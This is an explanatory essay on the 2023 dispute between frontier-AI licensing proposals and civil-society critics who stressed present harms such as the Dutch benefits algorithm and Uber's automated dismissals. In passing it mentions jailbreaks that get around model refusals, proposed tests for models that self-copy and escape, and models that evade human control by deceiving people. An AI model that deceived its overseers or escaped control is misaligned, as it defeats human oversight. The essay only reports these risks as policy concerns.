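# Present-harm critiques of frontier AI regulation in 2023 and the civil-society alternatives

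## The frontier proposals of 2023 and the groups that opposed them

In 2023 governments in the United States and Europe were debating how to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. One set of proposals, from researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, concerned "frontier AI", meaning models so capable that they might help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control. The researchers wanted safety standards, risk assessment before release and, for the most dangerous activities, licensing, which would require companies to get a government's permission before developing or releasing a model. Civil-rights groups, privacy and consumer organisations, trade unions and institutes that study the social effects of AI objected. They pointed to harms that AI systems already caused, such as unfair dismissal and discrimination in lending, and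 they distrusted an agenda that the largest companies were helping to write. Some of them published alternatives, the fullest being the Zero Trust AI Governance framework of August 2023.

### Foundation models and the Senate hearing

The frontier proposals dealt with foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on a broad body of data, and the developer or its customers can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared this method to auto-complete on a smartphone, on a much larger scale, in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023). Through this training, the model acquires general abilities, such as summarising documents and writing computer code.

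A company can offer such a model as a chatbot, sell other firms access to it for use in their own software, or publish it for anyone to download. One model may therefore support many products. By the spring of 2023, Khan Academy was using OpenAI's GPT-4 in a tutoring program, Morgan Stanley was using it in a document-search tool, and the payments company Stripe was using it for fraud detection. A legislator who wants to control the technology has to decide whether to regulate the model or its uses.

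That choice divided the witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI on May 16, 2023. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposed an agency that would license any project above a set level of capability and could later revoke the license. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

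Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system as capable as people across most tasks, not for the models of the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman named computing power as the easiest measure but preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. Small companies, academic researchers and open-source developers would be exempt from the strictest rules. In his written testimony, Altman made a looser request for "licensing or registration", which would allow for a requirement much lighter than obtaining permission.

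Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. Montgomery disagreed with both men, showing that large technology companies did not all want a licensing agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, as the European Union was then proposing to do in its AI Act. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency when existing regulators already had authority in their own fields.

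### What the frontier paper proposed

Two months later, 24 researchers included the licensing idea in a broader proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes what a regulatory regime for the most advanced models would need. Four of the researchers listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. The rest came mainly from universities and from policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped set the paper's direction, but according to a note under the list of names, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer.

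Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The risks they had in mind were serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society, on a global scale. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattack, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. Because the definition includes models that "could" be dangerous, the rules would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The researchers thought no model then in public use had reached this level of danger, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They left out narrow systems, such as software that searches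 for toxic molecules, because their developers know what they are for and more targeted law can deal with them.

A regulator also needs a way to tell in advance which models "could" be dangerous. One candidate was a threshold on the computation used in training, perhaps 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which may have been more than any developer had used by then. Such a threshold is simple, and a company can work out before training whether it will cross it. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and increasingly dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. "Frontier AI Regulation" admitted that it had no definition precise enough for a statute. Some of its authors would have preferred to cover any attempt to push past existing capabilities, so that regulators would not have to judge danger first.

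Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular uses would fall short because of how the models behave. New abilities can appear without warning, and nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might perform. Safeguards also fail, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta made its LLaMA model available to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several public websites. Rules for hospitals or police forces do not cover a criminal who has downloaded a general-purpose model at home. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that government should be able to intervene while a company is building a model, when it releases the model, and afterwards.

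The regime itself would have three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Developers, academics, consumer representatives and experts in AI ethics and safety would work out safety standards together, and governments could later turn these into law.
- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what companies were building, through disclosure and reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Governments would have a range of tools to make companies follow the standards, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can fine a company or shut it out of the market, up to licensing.

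Regulators could require a licence to release a model, as they do for drugs, or to develop one, as they do for experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States before anyone may test them. The argument for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. "Frontier AI Regulation" nevertheless said that licensing "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. It suggested that licensing the systems of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. It also conceded that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that obtained licences, an objection that critics made much more forcefully.

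Whatever the means of enforcement, a developer would have to meet at least four safety standards. First, it would assess each model's risks by testing for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Second, it would bring in outside experts and give them enough access, time and money to examine the model properly. Third, it would follow a fixed protocol, with four levels, that ties the release decision to the assessed risk. Fourth, it would monitor the model after release, repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly.

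| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release the model with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Restrict transfer of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
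| Some severe risks, alongside safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and bans on certain applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withhold the model, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

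All four examples come from biology. A program that wrongly rejected job applicants would fall in the top row, if it counted as frontier AI at all. Anderljung and colleagues still wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems. They described frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies, but left the other parts to other people.

### Bletchley Park and the critics

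The frontier idea soon reached heads of government. On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as the first meeting of its kind, held to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also published by the UK Government. It defines "frontier" AI a little differently from the July paper, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. The signatories acknowledged that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and that bias and privacy needed attention, but the joint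 work they planned was about frontier risk.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, listed the signatories by type, and the list fairly represents the opposition. It included the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI and proposes policy. The institute, founded in 2017, had published a report that April on the concentration of power in the technology industry, according to AIhub's *2023 Landscape* (2023). Privacy International and the Open Rights Group signed for privacy and digital rights, Consumers International for consumers, and Amnesty International and Liberty for human rights. Among the trade unions, Britain's Trades Union Congress, whose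 48 member unions have 5.5 million members, helped to coordinate the letter, and the American federation AFL-CIO signed it.

In the United States, the consumer group Public Citizen compiled its own list of generative AI's dangers, including financial fraud, quack medical advice and the concentration of economic power in a few giant companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for American Progress led a letter asking President Biden to include the protections from his administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in a coming executive order, as reported in CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*.

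These groups held different views. Those who signed the letter to Sunak dismissed existential risk as remote and speculative. A smaller set of critics who attended the summit took a milder position in a statement of November 1, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They too wanted governments to enforce existing law first and to stop concentrating narrowly on frontier models. But they also asked for compulsory independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and deployment, which is close to what the frontier paper had recommended for frontier models. The signatories included academics such as Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Jess Whittlestone, one of the frontier paper's six lead authors, worked.

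The critics were less enthusiastic about licensing. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, told The Verge after the May hearing that it might become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in remarks the institute republished. IBM had also opposed a new agency, for its own reasons, so doubts about licensing don't reliably show which camp someone belonged to.

### The Zero Trust AI Governance framework

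AI Now wrote the fullest alternative with two other American organisations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of the large technology companies. They published it on August 10, 2023, and Accountable Tech (2023) pointed out in its announcement that the hacker convention DEF CON 31 would open a public "red teaming" event, in which people attack a system to find its faults, in Las Vegas the next day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) had announced in May that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers would submit their models. By the organisers' count in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part.

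Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, which had helped design the challenge, considered it a success. He wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) that outside testers could uncover bias and privacy failures as well as security flaws, and that the organisers would share their data with the companies to help them improve their models. But the companies' participation was voluntary, as were the safety commitments that several of them had made to the White House in July. The three groups offered their framework as an antidote to this kind of self-regulation.

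They took the name from computer security. Older corporate networks tend to treat whatever is inside the perimeter as safe. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an approach in which no user or device is trusted merely for being on the company's network or belonging to the company. The system checks identity and permission before it opens each session. Applied to regulation, this means that a company's products should not be presumed safe because of its reputation or published principles. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that the aim was to flip the premise that companies can regulate themselves. The metaphor fits only part of the plan, because a security system grants access to whoever passes the check, whereas the framework would also forbid some uses of AI regardless of the evidence a company produced.

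Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) has three principles:

1. Governments should start at once by vigorously enforcing the laws that already apply to AI, including those on discrimination, consumer protection and competition.
2. Legislators should adopt bright-line rules, which forbid a defined act outright with no case-by-case weighing of costs and benefits.
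3. Companies should carry the burden of proof at each phase of a system's life, so that they must supply the evidence that it is not harmful and lose if the evidence falls short.

The groups used drug approval as a guide for the third principle, as Marcus had in May and the frontier paper had in July. They added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and Winters said that they were not endorsing a new regulator. Their requirements would also cover more kinds of system than Anderljung and colleagues had proposed to regulate. Programs that screen job applicants or look for early signs of disease would be covered as well as large language models, with different tests for each.

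On November 3, the day after the Bletchley summit closed, Barack Obama included the framework in a public list of what he had been reading about AI. EPIC (2023) announced this the same day.

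## The objection that extreme-risk regulation neglects present harms

Campaigners made this objection in an open letter to Rishi Sunak on October 30, 2023. Three British organisations coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The European and international trade union confederations also signed, as did the free-expression group Article 19, the digital-rights group Access Now, the Open Data Institute and Mozilla. The harms they listed, as Cantwell-Corn quoted them, were algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants by identity or postcode, authoritarian biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and a handful of technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

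The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from AI systems and objected that the makers of those systems now wanted to shape the rules. Critics in 2023 often combined several complaints in this way, although evidence for one may not support another. Three of the complaints concern the neglect of present harms, and they are easier to judge separately.

The scope claim is that frontier rules would miss most of the AI systems already injuring people, because the rules apply only to highly capable general-purpose models and most of these systems are specialised tools. On this view, even a perfectly enforced frontier law would do nothing for most of today's victims. The letter's examples support this claim, and Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions.

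The attention claim is about politics. It assumes that governments and the press have limited time, that talk of human extinction uses some of it up, and that they would otherwise have spent it on present harms. The journal Nature's editors argued along these lines in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (April 2023), the research institute Data & Society raised a slightly different worry, that both hype and "catastrophizing" hide how few private companies are choosing the direction of AI for everyone else. The institute wanted enforceable rules based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

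The delay claim is that extreme-risk regulation postpones companies' accountability. Executives ask for rules on systems more advanced than any they sell, which burden them little for now, and their existing products carry no new liability while legislators work on those rules. Sarah Myers West made this argument after the Senate hearing of May 2023, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished. She said that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future", usually by talking about artificial general intelligence.

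### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Amnesty International UK countered the talk of existential threats with an example of present harm. Damini Satija, head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, noted that Sunak had promoted AI tools the week before as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraudsters. The Dutch tax authority had already tried something similar, with disastrous results.

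Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income ones. It pays in advance and corrects the amount later, so an error can leave a family owing a great deal. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using what it called a risk classification model to find inaccurate applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

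The developers built the model from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen risk factors and added up points for each factor, so applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. Low scores led to automatic approval. Applications with the highest scores went to a civil servant for manual review, and the authority held back payment in the meantime. The civil servant did not learn why the score was high. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

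The model also kept learning from officials' decisions. A.C. van Huffelen, then junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021), told parliament that the model regularly recalculated which factors best predicted an incorrect application, using correlations alone. Some of the first training examples came from a register of suspected fraud. Officials also checked by hand every application from people on a watch list, and the outcomes went back into the training data. If officials were too hard on some group, the model could learn to send them more applications from that group.

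Officials reviewing a family's benefit applied the law so strictly that they could cancel all of it over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. They then demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials presumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. They had an incentive to be harsh, because the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Parents lost jobs and homes, marriages broke up, and some parents lost custody of their children. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

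The government later examined which applications officials had checked on the model's advice. There were about 26,000 reviews of childcare benefits between 2014 and 2019. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the resulting report to parliament, compares the people selected with everyone who received the benefit:

| Characteristic | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
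| Average annual income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median time since activation of the citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row matters because the tax authority used the age of a person's citizen service number to work out how long they had been in the country. The model could therefore still have picked out immigrants if the citizenship question had been deleted. The government's analysts said the pattern arose partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. They also said that nobody could isolate the effect of any single factor, since the model weighed the factors in combination.

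Amnesty itself described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. Van Huffelen stressed that the model never decided who was entitled to a benefit, and that a separate team investigating whole childcare providers did not use it. Officials also profiled people without it. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Any AI law would have left the harsh benefits rules and this manual profiling in place. But the model helped to determine who faced those rules, and it selected poor single parents and recent immigrants far more often than others. The government accepted in its analysis that closer scrutiny could bring disproportionate harm, because a small error had such large consequences.

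The number of victims is in dispute. The government has compensated 44,000 people. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. According to NRC's sources, the government assumed that the tax authority had stopped these parents' benefits without a warning letter, although its records showed that many letters had gone out. S.T.P.H. Palmen, writing in July as Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), called this account incorrect and incomplete. Palmen argued that the records prove only that officials sent a standard letter and don't show how a parent responded. Even if NRC is right, as many as 24,000 people had a genuine claim.

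### What the frontier definition leaves out

The Dutch model falls outside the frontier definition for two separate reasons. It was not a foundation model, since its developers built it from benefit applications to score such applications. The harm was terrible for the families, but it was not physical injury or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale.

Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to more targeted law, adding in a note that if existing law has gaps, changing it would be "appropriate and urgent". They also thought liability was easier to establish for a dangerous narrow model, because its developer can usually foresee the harm. They were writing about chemistry and biology, and do not seem to have been considering models used in welfare offices.

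Part of the reasoning still applies to the Dutch model, even though no unexpected ability emerged in it. The tax authority knowingly gave the model information about citizenship. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority eventually used existing law to fine the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' dual nationality, which the regulator considered unlawful and discriminatory. But the regulator published its investigation in July 2020, eight months after officials had stopped using the model to select applications. The harm was foreseeable, but nobody with the power to stop it was checking for it. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the effects on human rights before it began, and that responsibility for oversight was scattered.

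Replacing the Dutch model with a modern large language model would not change the result much. The language model might count as frontier AI, and its developer would then have to test whether it could help someone make a weapon or escape human control. If it passed, the tax authority could buy access and use it to rank parents by suspicion, and the frontier standards would not specifically address that use. Critics tended to focus on the exclusion of narrow systems, but the high severity threshold excludes at least as much.

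The letter's lending example works the same way. A lender that scores applicants by postcode can discriminate by ethnicity without asking about it. Amnesty uses postcodes as an example of a proxy, a seemingly neutral piece of information that is correlated with something like nationality. The letter names no lender, so its example doesn't show how common this harm is. Still, a credit-scoring program is a narrow system that harms one applicant at a time, and no frontier rule would cover it.

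Anderljung and colleagues include an example of deception in the frontier paper to show how fast AI capabilities spread. In February 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia published StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic photographs of people who don't exist, and later that year fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces were discovered. But the July 2023 definition would not cover StyleGAN, because a program that only makes faces is a narrow model.

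The scope claim correctly describes what frontier regulation covers, but whether it is an objection depends on what else governments do. Anderljung and colleagues wanted other policies to see current risks "urgently addressed", and they suggested that versions of their own safety standards could apply to current models too, with some covering foundation models in general. It is hard to fault them for leaving a problem to other laws when they say plainly that those laws are needed. The criticism has more force against a government that adopts the frontier rules and never adopts the rest. The scope claim's force as an objection therefore depends heavily on the attention claim, which is much harder to test.

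### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

One version of the attention claim is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link in this chain. ChatGPT may instead have produced the interest and investment, and the speed of the development that followed may have made more people worry about extinction. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce concern about current harms, since companies have an obvious reason to worry about any harm that damages their brand.

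The Dutch scandal also poses a problem for the attention claim. Officials used the model from 2013 to 2019, and the public argument about extinction became prominent only after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Secrecy, weak oversight and political eagerness to catch fraudsters were enough for ministers to neglect these warnings, without a debate about extinction to distract them.

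The best direct evidence comes from three experiments on public opinion, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested what they called the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people recruited through the online panel Prolific. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

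The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one subject: AI as a threat to human existence, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

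The headlines about existential risk did make people take existential risk more seriously. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. For the distraction hypothesis, the important question is what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
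|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

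A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered, some of which would look significant by chance. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred, but after the adjustment this result narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold. It did not recur in the larger third study, though that study was not an exact replication because it had no British participants.

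In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact.

The experiments do not settle the matter, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". They measured what people thought after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give both kinds of risk a high score, whereas a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a ministry has a fixed number of officials who understand the subject. The public could become more worried about both kinds of risk while legislators spent the whole session on biological weapons.

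*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, similarly interprets the experiments as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals. The experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It describes the question as still contested.

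Newer work on public opinion makes mass distraction look less likely still. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., November 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out what would mobilise the public. It concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. Concern rose when the messages dealt with closer matters, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction hold the public's interest so poorly, they probably don't displace much concern about other issues. But neither study covers the much smaller group of people who set the agenda of a summit.

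There is less evidence about legislators. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee responsible did not rule out catastrophe, but it considered cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation more immediate. So at least some legislators had heard the claim about attention and agreed with it. But these security risks differ from the harms the letter's signatories cared about, such as unfair dismissal and loans decided by postcode, so policymakers who turn back to present harms may focus on different ones.

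The Bletchley summit is the clearest example of a government devoting time to frontier risk, but it doesn't show what Sunak's government would otherwise have done with that time. Sunak had just been promoting AI to catch benefit cheats, so he was not obviously about to restrain it. To test the claim of neglect properly, someone would have to count hearings, budgets and specialist staff before and after extinction became a political subject, and compare them with some estimate of what would have happened anyway.

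### Putting accountability off

The delay claim has firmer support in what advocates of frontier rules said. West was right about the timing, because the licences Altman proposed and the frontier paper's standards were both meant mainly for models more capable than those of 2023. The special duties would have begun with a later product, so a company could support them in 2023 without changing anything it was selling.

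The rest of the claim is true only if legislators accept these later duties in place of liability for current products. West feared that a licensed company would carry on as before and face no "real liability when these systems go wrong". A licence would remove that liability if a statute or a court treated it as a defence against claims by injured people. Without such a rule, a worker or borrower could sue over an existing system even if its maker would later need a licence for a more powerful one.

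Critics also disagreed about how deliberately companies were using talk of the future. West described a habit of industry figures, while Data & Society was more generous to the people behind the March 2023 letter that asked AI companies to pause work on more powerful systems. It called the letter clever rhetoric but accepted that some signatories were sincere. It objected that they left the industry to decide what counted as safe, which is a problem whether or not anyone is acting in bad faith. Even *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of the distraction argument as a whole, grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms.

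Accountability can also come very late when nobody is talking about the future. Dutch officials stopped using the risk model to select applications in November 2019. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for compensation beyond the standard payment, and the committee originally handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish. State Secretary for Finance Palmen has moved the parents to faster procedures and aims to pay all of them by the end of 2027.

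## Harms to workers and bargaining as an alternative to licensing

The letter to Sunak listed "being fired from your job by algorithm" first among present harms. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, whom Cantwell-Corn quoted, complained that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired while working people had no say. A licensing agency would leave decisions about AI to officials and the companies they license, whereas the unions wanted workers to share in those decisions.

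### Dismissal by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, pay, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing companies depend on it, and their drivers brought the best-documented dispute of 2023. On April 4 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers, most of them based in Britain, had brought against Uber and Ola under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made by software alone, and the right to know how such decisions are made.

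Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, Uber told them they had committed fraud, and nobody at the company spoke to them or heard their side. Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software signalled possible fraud. The judges knew of no case in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning before deciding what to do. They held that the dismissals counted as fully automated because the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

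The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists other decisions that met the same legal test, including assigning rides, calculating prices and giving drivers a "fraud probability score". Both companies wanted to keep their fraud detection secret, partly because drivers who understood it might evade it. The court found this secrecy disproportionate given the effect of an unexplained dismissal.

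The drivers won, but Uber still did not properly explain their dismissals. The court had ordered it to disclose which factors led to the dismissals and roughly how much each one counted. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, the company sent only more detail about the human review that the judges had already rejected. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a lower court imposed the €584,000 penalty that October, equivalent to 146 days at the €4,000 it set for each further day of delay.

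The Dutch data protection authority took longer but imposed a much larger penalty. In August 2026 it fined Uber almost €825 million over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's system had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and permanently removed some whose customer ratings stayed low. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, but Uber has appealed against the fine. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent removal and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

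Nobody has a good count of how often platforms wrongly suspend workers across the industry. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The survey covers only one state and relies on workers' own reports, but if it is even roughly right, wrongful suspension is a routine part of the job.

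### The people who label the data

AI companies also rely on workers whom they don't employ directly. To stop a chatbot from producing descriptions of abuse, a developer can train a filter on examples of such text that people have read and labeled. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had obtained such labels through a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

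Screening content for social media is similar work. *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), AI Now's April report, cites a 2022 investigation whose headline described TikTok's moderators as traumatised and paid $10 a day. The evidence is mostly journalism and interviews with a few workers. It is enough to establish that these conditions existed at particular contractors, but not to estimate the average wage of a data worker.

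### Replacement and cheaper work

In 2023 critics had less evidence that AI would replace paid work, because ChatGPT was less than a year old when Hollywood's writers went on strike that May. The writers were trying to prevent a harm that had barely begun. They worried that AI could make their jobs worse as well as eliminate them. For example, a studio could have a chatbot produce a bad screenplay and then hire a writer to fix it for the lower fee paid for a rewrite.

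Some later figures on jobs need care because they record only what employers say. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which companies gave AI as a reason. That count could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales, or too low, because a company may keep quiet about AI to avoid a quarrel with its staff.

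Researchers with payroll or administrative records can instead measure what happened to workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. They allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but something else about those occupations could still explain part of the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Both studies came too early to capture the AI agents that companies were using by late 2026. On this evidence, AI may have made it harder for young people to get started in some occupations, but it had not caused a general loss of work by 2025.

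### Why a capability test would miss these harms

Uber's software would pass the frontier paper's tests for dangerous capabilities and controllability, because scoring drivers for fraud is not a dangerous capability and the software did what Uber wanted. Drivers were harmed because Uber could act on the scores without hearing their side.

Testing a finished chatbot does not reveal how much the people who labelled its training data were paid. Frontier safety standards could even increase the harm to these workers, because a developer that has to prevent more kinds of dangerous output may need more people to read examples of it. Tests also miss the harm of replacement, since a model that gets better at following instructions to write a screenplay does better on controllability while making it easier for a studio to do without a writer.

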